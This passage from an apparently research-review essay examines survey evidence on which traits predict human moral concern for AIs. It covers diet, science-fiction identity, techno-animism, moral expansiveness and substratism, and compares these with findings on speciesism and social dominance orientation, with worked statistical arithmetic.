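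These problems make the exact size of the correlation hard to interpret. Concern for AIs also correlated positively with concern for the environment, which we would expect both from shared wording and from a generally wide moral circle. If the correlation with concern for animals were clearly higher than this one, it would suggest that people connect animals and AIs in particular. Pauketat and colleagues have published the survey data, so other researchers can test whether concern for animals still predicts concern for AIs among people who care equally about the environment.

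### Who shows more concern for AI

Pauketat and colleagues used regressions to test what predicted greater moral consideration of AIs. They first entered demographics, including age, income, politics and diet, and then added psychological tendencies. They compared each diet group with the largest, meat-eaters, so the coefficient for vegans is the predicted difference between vegans and meat-eaters who are alike on the other variables in the model. The predictors that stood out were a vegan diet, exposure to stories and information about AI, belief in spirits in technology, and low substratism. Age and gender also predicted concern fairly consistently.

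The vegan result is the most relevant to animals, but it depends on very few people. In 2024 only 0.5 percent of the Ipsos sample was vegan, or about five respondents. If vegans were equally rare in 2021, the sample of 1,232 contained about six. An average from six people has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and even if 1 percent of the sample was vegan, the margin would be nearly 0.6. Only a very large difference between vegans and meat-eaters would therefore be statistically significant. Significant differences in such small groups are often overestimates, because the result is more likely to reach significance when the few vegans sampled happen to be unusually sympathetic to AIs.

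These regressions also did not include concern for animals as a predictor, so the coefficient for vegan diet may reflect that concern, a willingness to hold unusual moral views, or something else that vegans have in common. Diet was less prominent in later analyses. In a smaller study by Pauketat and Anthis, it was not among the strongest predictors. When *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* pooled the 2021 and 2023 waves, it reported four predictors, of which exposure to AI content was the strongest. Diet was not among the four.

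Exposure to AI stories and information predicted five of the six indices of moral consideration in 2021, while owning a robot or AI device predicted none. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that stories and information may shape opinion more than ownership does. But their exposure score averages one question about reading or watching material on AI with another about how often people interact with devices that respond to them and choose their own behaviour, so frequent use may account for part of the result. People who already sympathise with robots may also seek out films and books about them.

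Belief in spirits in technology, or techno-animism, measured with statements such as "Artificial beings contain a spirit," predicted concern more strongly and consistently than the tendency to see human qualities in machines did. Low substratism also predicted concern, but the two measures overlap heavily, because people who deny that artificial beings "always count for less than humans" have already expressed most of the concern being measured. This result shows that respondents were fairly consistent about AIs and has no bearing on their attitudes toward animals.

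Individual predictors like these are a poor guide to the averages of whole groups. The Prolific sample had twice the proportion of vegans and vegetarians as the Ipsos sample, and more exposure to AI stories and news. Based on the 2021 regressions, it should have shown more concern for AIs, but it averaged 2.51 on the index of concern for particular kinds of AI, compared with 2.94 in the Ipsos sample. Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4 percent of this gap. Many experiments on attitudes to AI recruit through Prolific, so they may understate the average American's concern. The gap in averages does not show whether their estimates of the correlation between attitudes are also wrong.

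### Is this a generally wider moral circle?

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that moral consideration may spill over from one kind of being to another, as part of a "generalized moral circle expansion". They base this on the positive correlations and the finding that vegans care more about AIs. Veganism usually involves a sense of obligation to animals but not necessarily to every sentient being, so the researchers would not expect this finding unless concern for one group extends to others.

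The correlation with concern for the environment fits this idea better than some alternatives. The belief that suffering matters in any kind of body would link animals with sentient AIs, but it would give people no direct reason to care about forests or rivers, which cannot suffer. A readiness to include many different things would link all three. However, political views or age could also explain the link, because a correlation between two ratings does not control for either, and both predicted at least some attitudes to AI in the regressions. The strong results for AI stories and techno-animism also suggest that much of the variation in concern for AIs comes from how people think about technology. Generalized expansion is compatible with this but doesn't explain it.

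"Expansion" also implies change. A survey that measures people once can identify those with wide moral circles, but it can't show whether they cared about animals first or whether anyone's circle has grown. The repeated waves show little sign of growth for AI. Inclusion of sentient AIs did not rise between 2021 and 2023, and it trailed inclusion of animals and the environment by about the same amount.

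In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues found no significant difference between average concern for exact digital copies of animals, one of the 11 kinds of AI in the survey, and average concern for animal-like companion robots, human-like retail robots or AI personal assistants. If concern for animals carried over readily to machines, we might expect the copies to receive more concern than the others. But respondents may have doubted that a digital copy of a dog could feel anything, since the question did not specify that it could. And because this is a comparison of averages, people who love dogs might still care more than others about the digital copy.

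## Which traits predict concern for AI: moral expansiveness, diet and attitudes to technology

Concern for AI depends more on how people think about artificial beings than on how wide their moral circles are or whether they eat meat. The most detailed evidence comes from the 2022 study by Pauketat and Anthis, which measured many traits that the national surveys left out. They recruited 300 Americans through Prolific in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. The sample was fairly young and leaned liberal. Pauketat and colleagues found that a later Prolific sample was also more liberal, and more educated, than a national one.

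### Nine outcomes and six steps

Pauketat and Anthis measured nine outcomes. Participants rated the mental capacities of current AIs and of future AIs, and said whether the feelings of each were worth as much as human feelings. They placed 12 entities in circles of moral concern. They also rated their willingness to campaign for AI rights and their support for policies such as a ban on cruel treatment of robots, and could donate part of a $2 bonus to charity. To measure the last outcome, the exclusion of AIs from fairness, participants rated three statements, such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". The researchers reversed these ratings so that higher scores meant more exclusion. Participants leaned toward exclusion on average, scoring 5.00 on a scale from 1 to 7.

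The researchers predicted each outcome using hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in steps and measures how much more variance the model explains after each step. They started with demographics and general traits and ended with attitudes and emotions about AI, because they assumed that specific attitudes build on general ones. The table shows the additional variance explained at each step for two of the outcomes.

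| Step | Predictors added | Exclusion of AIs from fairness | Moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics, including diet, politics and contact with AI | 13% | 3% |
| 2 | Future orientation, abstract thinking | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation, science-fiction identity | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | Human-centred norms, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness, techno-animism | 21% | 5% |
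| 5 | Affinity for technology, substratism, human-AI overlap, two kinds of threat | 20% | 4% |
| 6 | Positive and negative emotions toward AIs | 5% | 1% |
| | **Total (before rounding)** | **70%** | **17%** |

With 30 predictors, counting each demographic category separately, and 282 participants, the model would explain about 11 percent of the variance on average by chance, even if none of the predictors were related to the outcome. After adjustment for this, it explained 66 percent of the variance in exclusion of AIs from fairness but only 7 percent of the variance in moral expansiveness, the width of a person's moral circle.

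### Attitudes to artificial beings predicted exclusion best

The next table gives standardized coefficients for excluding AIs from fairness. A positive coefficient means that people who score higher exclude AIs more.

| Predictor | What it measures | β |
|---|---|---|
| Substratism | Belief that artificial beings count for less | .48 |
| Techno-animism | Belief in spirits in technology and in blurred boundaries between it and humanity | −.38 |
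| Science-fiction identity | Being glad to be a science-fiction fan | −.36 |
| Positive emotions | Respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement toward AIs | −.29 |
| Human-AI overlap | How connected humans and AIs seem | −.15 |
| Human-centred norms | How far friends and family put humans first | .15 |
| Realistic threat | Worry about robots taking jobs, for example | .06 |
| Affinity for technology | Relating well to machines | −.04 |
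| Dietary restriction | Limiting animal products | −.04 |
| Social dominance orientation | Preferring some groups to rank above others | .02 |

The coefficient for substratism corresponds to about 0.8 points on the seven-point exclusion scale per standard deviation. The sizes of the coefficients do not reliably rank the predictors, because each coefficient comes from the step at which its predictor entered the model. The coefficient for science-fiction identity is adjusted for demographics and general outlook but not for substratism, whereas the coefficient for substratism is adjusted for science-fiction identity. If science-fiction fans are less substratist than other people, the coefficient for science-fiction identity would shrink in the final model. Fandom could still matter, because stories about androids may be part of the reason fans are less substratist.

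As in the national surveys, substratism is so close in meaning to the outcome that its coefficient explains little. The same is true, less obviously, of positive emotions. That index includes compassion, which Pauketat and Anthis define as a response to others' suffering combined with a wish to help, so a person who feels compassion for AIs already shows moral concern for them.

Science-fiction identity is more informative because being a fan does not commit anyone to a view about how to treat robots. Step 3 added 11 percentage points of explained variance, almost all of it from fandom, since social dominance orientation had a coefficient near zero. By the end of step 4, before substratism was added, the model explained 45 percent of the variance. Attitudes to artificial beings therefore vary with tastes and beliefs that are not just restatements of moral concern. But, as in the national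 surveys, people who already sympathise with AIs may seek out stories about them.

These results only partly support the idea that concern for AI depends on attitudes to technology. Affinity for technology and fear of its effects, the two most obvious attitudes, predicted almost nothing. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that worries about AI may matter only when something brings them to mind, such as an article about robots replacing workers. Their measure of threat to human identity was also unreliable, with an alpha of .50. The successful predictors have to do with what people imagine an artificial being to be. A programmer who is comfortable with technology might still regard all machines as tools.

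Many of the study's other predictors came from research on human prejudice and on animals. Pauketat and Anthis conclude that predictors tied explicitly to AI were generally stronger. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things, had been important in earlier research but predicted only two of the nine outcomes, both about current AIs. Human-centred norms were a somewhat better predictor. One of the four statements in that measure is that most people important to the participant eat meat, and another is that these people think robots cannot have feelings. Either statement could explain the result, so it doesn't establish that people from meat-eating families exclude AIs more.

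### Human superiority and animism in the United States and Japan

A much larger survey measured beliefs about human superiority separately from beliefs about robots. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese people how acceptable it is to mistreat a humanoid robot, for example by repeatedly firing a pellet gun at it. They also measured anthropocentrism (for example, the belief that humans are the most advanced form of life on earth) and animism (for example, the belief that handmade objects acquire part of their maker's soul).

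Ikari and colleagues found that Japanese participants objected to mistreating robots more than American participants did, by about half a standard deviation. Americans objected less if they were more anthropocentric, while Japanese participants objected more if they were more animistic. These values explained the differences between people better than religious belief and attendance did. The associations held after controlling for empathy, exposure to robots, age, gender and education, so they do not merely reflect kind people objecting to cruelty.

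The American result is closer to a link with speciesism than anything in the study by Pauketat and Anthis. Anthropocentrism is the view that humans rank above the rest of nature, which gives people who hold it a reason to disregard both animals and robots. But it is broader than speciesism, because the rest of nature includes forests and rivers. The outcome is also broader than moral concern, since someone can object to shooting a robot because it belongs to somebody else or because they dislike what the shooting reveals about the shooter.

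The Japanese result suggests that people can come to care about robots without thinking about animals. Those who feel that objects have something like a soul may feel the same about machines, whether or not the machines can suffer. Pauketat and Anthis found a similar association among Americans, but they asked about technology, whereas Ikari and colleagues asked about objects in general. If the basis of concern differs between countries, the correlation between concern for animals and concern for AI may differ too, and most of the evidence on that correlation comes from the United States.

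### Moral expansiveness was only weakly related to concern for AI

People with wider moral circles showed only slightly more concern for AI. Pauketat and Anthis treated moral expansiveness as an outcome, so they reported its correlations with the other outcomes but did not use it as a predictor. The table keeps the signs as reported, so the negative correlation means people with wider circles excluded AIs less.

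| Outcome | Correlation with moral expansiveness |
|---|---|
| Mental capacities of current AIs | .08 |
| Mental capacities of future AIs | .16 |
| Worth of current AIs' feelings | .24 |
| Worth of future AIs' feelings | .25 |
| Exclusion of AIs from fairness | −.26 |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights | .24 |
| Support for AI rights policies | .30 |

Even the largest of these correlations explains only 9 percent of the variance. Campaigning, policy support, the worth of future AIs' feelings and exclusion from fairness correlated much more strongly with each other, at between .72 and .81 in absolute value. Measurement error is not the main reason for the difference, because correcting for the reliability of the two measures would raise the correlation with policy support only from .30 to about .36.

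The true relationship may be weaker still, because two of the 12 entities are robots and AIs. Suppose that the combined rating of these two entities has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and correlates at .50 with policy support, while the other ten ratings are unrelated to either. The standard deviation of the total was 4.78, so the total would still correlate with policy support at

.50 × 1.8 / 4.78 ≈ .19

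In this invented case, well over half of the reported correlation would come from asking about AI twice. The true proportion could be smaller, but it cannot be calculated from the total.

The list of entities used to measure moral expansiveness also includes chimpanzees and chickens. A fair test of whether moral expansiveness explains the link between concern for animals and concern for AI would therefore use only the other eight entities.

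The clearest predictors of moral expansiveness were abstract thinking (coefficient .19) and global citizenship, a sense of responsibility to the whole world (.23). Science-fiction identity and techno-animism had coefficients of only .07 and .02, although both strongly predicted whether people excluded AIs. Similarly, younger people seem to be more open to AIs without having wider moral circles in general. Participants under 42 averaged about 4.8 on the seven-point scale for excluding AIs, compared with about 5.6 for older participants, but moral expansiveness did not differ significantly between generations. This comparison was exploratory and included only 22 people over 57.

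Pauketat and Anthis also used a cluster analysis, which sorts participants into groups with similar answers. The groups had low, medium and high concern for AI, and the high group was also more morally expansive. Some difference in moral expansiveness was to be expected, because the analysis used it to form the groups, alongside many ratings of AI that correlated with it. The result is therefore limited evidence that some people have broader moral concern in general.

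### Animals grouped with people, and AI with apple trees

A total score doesn't show which entities people place together, so Pauketat and Anthis ran a factor analysis of 38 answers, including the 12 placements in the moral circle. An answer's loading on a factor measures how closely the answer follows that factor, and they counted an answer as part of a factor if its loading was .35 or more. Six factors fitted the answers best. Three are relevant to the moral circle, and the researchers called them comfortable expansion, novel expansion and practical consideration. Practical consideration covers fairness, rights and policies for AIs.

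| Entity | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | .70 | −.09 | −.06 |
| Person of a different religion | .78 | −.05 | −.04 |
| Charity worker | .70 | −.03 | .01 |
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Murderer | .43 | −.03 | .01 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
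| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |

Concern for chimpanzees and chickens fell mainly under the same factor as concern for neighbours and refugees. People who brought refugees further into their moral circles tended to do the same with chickens. Concern for robots and AIs fell partly under a factor with concern for apple trees and partly under one with opinions about AI rights. Coral reefs and family members, which are not in the table, did not fit clearly under any factor.

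The division is less sharp than the names of the factors suggest. Chimpanzees and chickens also have loadings of .26 and .28 on novel expansion, whereas the humans' loadings are around zero. Multiplying two entities' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives a rough estimate of how strongly their ratings correlate. For chimpanzees and AIs, using all six factors in the order of the published analysis, the sum is

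(.09 × .39) + (.57 × .16) + (.02 × .11) + (−.11 × .12) + (−.06 × −.01) + (.26 × .37) ≈ .21

The estimate is .20 for AIs and chickens, but only .05 to .10 for AIs and the five kinds of people in the table. So people who bring AIs further into the moral circle also seem to bring animals further in, and this link is stronger than the one between AIs and other humans. But the estimates for AIs with apple trees (.21) and coral reefs (.17) are similar to the one for chickens, so they give no sign that people connect AIs with animals in particular, as they might if they cared about both because both could suffer. Small differences between the estimates mean little, because the calculation assumes the factors are unrelated, although the analysis allowed them to correlate.

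The factors come from one fairly small sample. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, a six-factor model scored .88, which is only moderate, and a single-factor model scored .50, which is very poor. The second result counts against the idea that all moral consideration comes from one underlying tendency. But the analysis included beliefs about AIs' minds as well as the moral circle, so it was a demanding test of that idea.

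### Is there a single width?

If moral circles differed only in width, one person would be more generous than another to every entity by about the same amount. Suppose Farah places chickens in the outer circle and robots on the fringes, while George places chickens on the fringes and robots outside. Farah is one step more generous to both, so her circle is wider. If George instead placed robots in the inner circle, neither would have the wider circle. The difference between their ratings would depend on the entity, which statisticians call an interaction between person and entity.

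Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, asked 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia to judge how much moral concern various targets deserve. They divided the variance in these judgments into differences between targets, differences between judges, and interactions between the two. All three were substantial, and interactions explained about as much variance as either of the others. Some people therefore grant more moral concern than others in general, but a rating also depends on which particular entities the judge cares about.

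In the Sentience Institute podcast interview *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion*, Wilks predicted that factors related to concern for animals would also be somewhat related to concern for AI, although people would find it harder to accept AIs. The factors Wilks mentioned, such as beauty and perceived intelligence, are characteristics of the animal or AI, not of the person judging it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* offers some support for this prediction, citing studies in which people showed more concern for AIs that seemed more human-like, more helpful to others or more able to feel. But even if the same characteristics increase concern for both animals and AIs, it doesn't follow that people who are more concerned about animals are also more concerned about AIs.

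The interactions found by Jaeger and Wilks also do not show which entities people tend to value together, but two studies of people's priorities give some idea. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, analysed surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25 percent valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature. A single scale from narrow to wide concern cannot describe people who value nature over humans, because it assumes that concern extends from family and friends to other humans before it reaches nature. Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people value nature at the expense of humans, so the two kinds of concern seem partly separate but not opposed.

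*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) describes a different pattern among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. They showed more concern than a comparison group for strangers, outgroups and animals, including animals with low sentience. But they showed less concern for friends and family, and no more for plants or natural environments. Their concern seems to depend on sentience, rather than simply being broader than other people's.

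The national surveys don't show whether people link animals with AIs because both might suffer or because they readily extend moral concern to many kinds of things. In Pauketat and Anthis's study of mostly ordinary Americans, AIs were grouped with apple trees, which fits the second explanation better.

### Diet predicted donations but not concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis did not use the Speciesism Scale, so diet was the closest proxy in their study for how people treat animals. They compared meat-eaters with everyone who restricted animal products. The coefficients were −.04 for excluding AIs from fairness, .08 for attributing mental capacities to future AIs and .07 for moral expansiveness. All three are in the direction of more concern among people who restricted animal products, but none is statistically significant.

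This does not rule out a moderate difference. The published coefficients imply that roughly 15 percent of the sample, or about 40 people, restricted animal products. They scored an estimated 0.18 points lower than meat-eaters on the seven-point scale of exclusion from fairness, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.69 points lower to 0.32 points higher. A difference of 0.69 points is about four-tenths of a standard deviation. The comparison also combines vegans with people who make smaller changes to their diets, which could hide an association like the one the AIMS survey found for vegans. Some people restrict meat for reasons that have little to do with concern for animals, such as health and religion.

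Diet was the strongest predictor of how much people donated. Participants could keep their $2 bonus or give some of it to one of five organisations working to reduce the suffering of nonhumans, and on average they gave 29 cents. Most of the donations went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The other three organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering, have closer connections to AI. Donations therefore mostly measured concern for animals, so it is unsurprising that people who avoid meat gave more.

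The donations offer a small test of whether concern for animals goes with concern for AI. People who donated more tended to exclude AIs from fairness slightly less (r = −.15) and to support AI rights policies slightly more (r = .13). Pauketat and Anthis suggest that moral consideration may generalize from animals to AIs, or from AIs to animals. Each correlation explains only about 2 percent of the variance, but one of the two measures is a decision about real money, which reduces the influence of similar wording and of habits in answering questionnaires. The correlations could still reflect general generosity, since people who readily give away a bonus may also be generous when they rate AIs. If the list had included a charity for humans, the researchers could have checked whether donors to animal charities were more concerned about AIs than other donors were.

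## Whether bias against AI belongs to a general pattern of prejudice

People who are prejudiced against one human group tend to be prejudiced against others and to be more speciesist. But they seem to be only slightly more biased against AI (substratism), if at all. Social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, can account for most of the link between ethnic prejudice and speciesism, but it predicts substratism only weakly. Speciesism and substratism may still go together, but a preference for hierarchy is unlikely to be the main reason.

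### How closely speciesism follows other prejudices

Research on speciesism provides a benchmark for the results on AI. Caviola and colleagues gave 242 Americans the Speciesism Scale along with established questionnaires on prejudice, ideology and personality. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with speciesism, before and after they controlled for social dominance orientation.

| Attitude or trait | Correlation with speciesism | Controlling for dominance |
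|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| System justification (seeing society as fair) | .25 | .15 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.17 | .05 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |

Speciesism's correlations with other prejudices vary more than we would expect if it were just another sign of a general tendency toward prejudice. It correlated more than twice as strongly with sexism as with homophobia. Measurement error doesn't explain the difference, because the homophobia questionnaire was slightly more reliable than the sexism one. Gender might explain part of it, since men averaged 3.82 on the Speciesism Scale and women 2.91. If men also scored higher on sexism, that would account for some of the correlation between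 the two attitudes.

Empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble, had the strongest correlation, and about two-thirds of it remained after the researchers controlled for dominance. Caviola and colleagues conclude that empathy leads to antispeciesism independently of dominance. A preference for hierarchy is therefore only one of several likely causes of bias, even against animals.

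Prejudice is also linked to what people eat. Faunalytics' *Devaluation Of Animals Is Linked To Devaluation Of Humans* summarises a second survey by Jaeger, which covered about 1,500 Dutch people. Those who were more prejudiced against immigrants and people of foreign descent ate meat more often and in larger amounts, and were less willing to buy substitutes. Of 11 such associations, eight remained after Jaeger controlled for demographic characteristics. Prejudice was no longer associated with guilt, the belief that meat production is morally acceptable or the belief that it is animal-friendly, but more prejudiced people still reported less discomfort and shame about using animals for food.

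### The social dominance model

Dhont and colleagues proposed that the desire for group dominance (social dominance orientation) underlies both speciesism and ethnic prejudice. They describe animals as perhaps the clearest example of a low-status outgroup. People who like hierarchies should therefore want humans to dominate animals, just as they want some human groups to dominate others. They borrowed their method from earlier work, which found that the correlation between racism and political conservatism largely disappears after controlling for social dominance orientation.

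Surveys can test the model. If it is right, dominance should correlate with both ethnic prejudice and speciesism, and controlling for dominance should remove most of the correlation between the two. But controlling for ethnic prejudice should not remove the correlation between dominance and speciesism. If it did, dominance might be related to speciesism only because dominant people tend to be racist.

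Dhont and colleagues surveyed 118 psychology students in Belgium, 198 people in the United Kingdom, most of them students, and 573 White Americans recruited online. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward groups such as Muslims, Black people and immigrants. They also rated 12 or 13 statements about uses of animals, including hunting, factory farming and the fur trade. The researchers combined these results with those from an earlier sample of 191 Canadian students.

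| Sample | Dominance and ethnic prejudice | Dominance and speciesism | Ethnic prejudice and speciesism | The same, controlling for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | .45 | .56 | .34 | .12 |
| Belgium | .56 | .40 | .32 | .13 |
| United Kingdom | .53 | .37 | .19 | .00 |
| United States | .42 | .40 | .21 | .04 |
| **Average** | **.46** | **.43** | **.24** | **.06** |

Simple arithmetic shows why the last column is so small. If dominance were the only thing connecting two attitudes, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with dominance. For ethnic prejudice and speciesism that is

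.46 × .43 ≈ .20

which is most of the observed .24. The other prediction also held. After the researchers controlled for ethnic prejudice, dominance still correlated with speciesism at .28 in Belgium, .32 in the United Kingdom and .35 in the United States.

Dhont and colleagues also tested right-wing authoritarianism, which combines deference to authority and convention with hostility toward people who defy them. It correlated with speciesism at between .24 and .29. But when the model also included dominance, the coefficients for authoritarianism were .11 in Belgium and .10 in the United Kingdom, and neither was significant. In the American sample, political conservatism predicted speciesism about as well as dominance did, even when the model included all three. Dhont and colleagues suggest that many people see animal rights as a left-wing cause and react to it on that basis.

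These results fit the model but don't establish that dominance causes either prejudice. The Belgian dominance questionnaire includes the statement "Some groups of people are simply not the equals of other groups". Someone who agrees may already be expressing ethnic prejudice, so controlling for dominance could remove part of that prejudice instead of revealing its cause.

The questionnaire about animals has problems too. Piazza objects that, like the Speciesism Scale, the questionnaire mostly measures support for exploiting animals. For example, one statement says that breeding animals for their skins is legitimate. Another puts human economic gain above setting aside land for wildlife. That is a question about environmental policy, so it could inflate the correlation with conservatism. *Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm to animals* used a narrower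 measure, moral judgments of harm done to animals, and found the expected relationship with social dominance orientation in two further studies.

Leite, Dhont and Hodson (2018), in *Longitudinal effects of human supremacy beliefs and vegetarianism threat on moral exclusion*, followed 219 Americans for 16 months. Belief in human supremacy over animals predicted the later moral exclusion of every kind of animal in the study, while seeing vegetarianism as a threat predicted the exclusion of only some, such as cows, pigs, chimpanzees and dolphins. Belief in human supremacy could also lower concern for AIs, but only if people think humans are superior to everything else, not just to animals.

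Research on speciesism has since grown considerably. Piazza refers readers to a 2026 review by Dhont and Hodson, *Speciesism and the psychology of animal exploitation*. Only a few studies have examined whether prejudice is related to attitudes to AI in the same way.

### Substratism is at most weakly related to other prejudices

The closest test for AI is *Substratism*, by Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis, Wilks and the psychologist Steve Loughnan. They ran five studies with 2,129 participants in total, and preregistered each one by recording their plans before collecting the data.

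In the first study, the researchers reduced a large pool of statements to eight. A single factor described the answers best, so people who devalue AIs in one respect tend to devalue them in others. The second and third studies confirmed this with new participants and compared substratism with other attitudes. Substratism correlated with some AI-related beliefs and behaviours, including how threatening people found AI and their interaction with it. But it had little or no correlation with other prejudices and their underlying causes. Ladak and his co-authors conclude that substratism has "some unique psychological explanations".

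The abstract doesn't list the prejudices or underlying causes that the researchers measured, and it gives no coefficients, including for the correlation between substratism and speciesism.

Small samples are unlikely to explain the weak results. The five studies averaged 426 participants, and at that size a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .10. If substratism correlated with ethnic prejudice as strongly as speciesism does (about .24), a study this large would almost certainly have detected the relationship.

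Reluctance to admit prejudice is also a poor explanation for the low correlation between racism and bias against AI. It could weaken the correlation, since many people hide racist views in surveys but have no reason to hide a low opinion of machines. But most people are equally free to say that animals matter less than humans, and speciesism still correlated with racism at .32. Habitual agreement with survey statements is a poor explanation too, because it would usually raise correlations between questionnaires.

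A weak correlation with racism nevertheless leaves open how substratism relates to speciesism. Suppose that racism correlates at .32 with speciesism and at zero with substratism. The correlation between speciesism and substratism could then be anything from

−√(1 − .32²) to √(1 − .32²)

or from about −.95 to .95. Racism leaves about 90 percent of the variance in speciesism unexplained, and that part could have a great deal in common with substratism or nothing at all. For example, some people who firmly believe in human equality may give little weight to anything that isn't human. They would score low on racism and high on both speciesism and substratism.

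### Choosing between humans, animals and AIs

The last two studies in *Substratism* tested whether the scale predicts decisions. People who scored higher were more likely to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charitable donations. Substratism also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

Choices between animals and AIs are the most informative because they can distinguish a bias against AIs from a general bias in favour of humans. If speciesism and substratism both measured only how far people put humans first, neither would help predict a choice that involves no humans. The table compares this possibility with that of two separate biases, one against animals and one against AIs.

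| Choice | Prediction if both scales measure one bias for humans | Prediction if the biases are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Both scales predict choosing the human | Speciesism predicts choosing the human |
| Human or AI | Both scales predict choosing the human | Substratism predicts choosing the human |
| Animal or AI | Neither scale predicts the choice | Substratism predicts choosing the animal, and speciesism the AI |

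The results for substratism match the right-hand column of the last row, so the substratism scale measures more than a preference for humans. People who score high on it seem to treat animals and AIs differently, which fits the idea that some people favour living things in general over machines.

A general preference for humans could still contribute to both scores, alongside a further bias against AIs. The abstract does not report whether speciesism predicted the same choices, which would help distinguish these possibilities. Someone who thinks that a pig can suffer and an AI can't would save the pig whatever the AI was made of, so the choices alone don't show that people object to what the AI is made of.

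### What a correlation of .16 implies

In an earlier study, Pauketat and Anthis found that substratism correlated with social dominance orientation at .16. Dominance therefore explains less than 3 percent of the variance in substratism, compared with about 18 percent in speciesism. Chance variation between samples is unlikely to account for the difference, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two correlations don't overlap. The interval for substratism runs from about .04 to .27, while the one Dhont and colleagues report for speciesism runs from .36 to .50.

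Multiplying correlations, as before, gives the correlation we would expect between each pair of attitudes if dominance were the only thing connecting them.

| Pair of attitudes | Correlations with dominance | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic prejudice and speciesism | .46 and .43 | .20 | .24 |
| Ethnic prejudice and substratism | .46 and .16 | .07 | |
| Speciesism and substratism | .43 and .16 | .07 | |

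An expected correlation of .07 between ethnic prejudice and substratism agrees well with the weak or absent correlations in *Substratism*. By the same calculation, dominance can contribute little to any link between speciesism and substratism. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the expected correlation is only .12. If researchers found a correlation of .30 between the two, most of it would need another explanation, such as belief in human supremacy, the width of people's moral circles or the similar wording of the questionnaires.

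Dominance was also a poor predictor of excluding AIs from fairness in the same study, with a coefficient of .02. The researchers added dominance to the model before substratism, so controlling for substratism does not explain the small coefficient. They had already controlled for politics, which overlaps with dominance, but in Dhont and colleagues' American sample, dominance still predicted speciesism after controlling for conservatism.

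### Were the participants too low in dominance?

One reply is that the AI studies recruited too few people who like hierarchy. Pauketat and Anthis used a fairly liberal online sample, and liberals tend to score low on social dominance orientation. If nearly everyone in a sample rejects hierarchy, social dominance orientation can explain little of their disagreement about AI.

But dominance was also low in the research on animals. On a scale from 1 to 7, Dhont and colleagues' participants averaged 2.98 in Belgium, 2.40 in the United Kingdom and 2.41 in the United States. Dominance still correlated with speciesism at .37 or higher in all three samples.

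The average matters less than how much people differ from each other. Suppose that dominance correlates with an attitude at *r* in one sample, and that dominance scores in a second sample have a standard deviation *u* times as large. If the underlying relationship is the same straight line, with equal scatter around it, the correlation in the second sample will be

*r*′ = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

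A narrower range of scores would reduce a correlation from .43 to .16 only if the sample's standard deviation on dominance were about a third of the general population's (*u* ≈ .34). Dhont and colleagues' American participants had a standard deviation of 1.41, so the sample's would have to be about 0.5, which means nearly everyone in it would have given much the same answers. A liberal sample might vary somewhat less than the general population, but probably not that much less.

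The formula would be misleading if dominance affected attitudes to AI only at the top of the scale. People who score 1, 2 or 3 might all have the same attitude to AIs, while the few who score 6 or 7 might be openly hostile to rights for machines. Researchers could check by recruiting many high scorers and testing whether the relationship is curved.

### Do people see AIs as a social group?

A more serious reply is that most people don't yet think of AIs as a group. Social dominance orientation is a preference about how groups should rank, so someone who sees a chatbot as a tool can place it below humans without favoring hierarchy among groups. If so, social dominance orientation might become a better predictor of bias against AI as people get used to AIs as coworkers and companions.

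Some evidence suggests that people already respond to AIs partly as they respond to human groups. Pauketat and Anthis cite research in which positive emotions predicted people's willingness to interact with robots, as they predict willingness to interact with other human groups. People also see robots as competitors for jobs and as a challenge to human uniqueness. Dhont and colleagues note that people high in dominance are especially prejudiced against low-status groups and groups that compete with their own. If people already saw AIs as competitors of this kind, we would expect a correlation stronger than .16.

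On the other hand, a person can fear losing their job to a machine without thinking of machines as a group. Researchers could test whether seeing AIs as a group matters by describing AIs to some participants as products and to others as a population with shared interests. If it does, dominance should predict substratism more strongly among participants given the second description.

Dhont and colleagues raise another possibility, which could explain why dominance matters more for animals. People who want a hierarchy among humans may resist raising the status of animals because this would also raise the status of people whom others compare to animals. In support, they cite Milfont and Sibley's finding on another form of exploitation, that dominance predicted support for a new mining operation only when the benefits would go solely to high-status groups.

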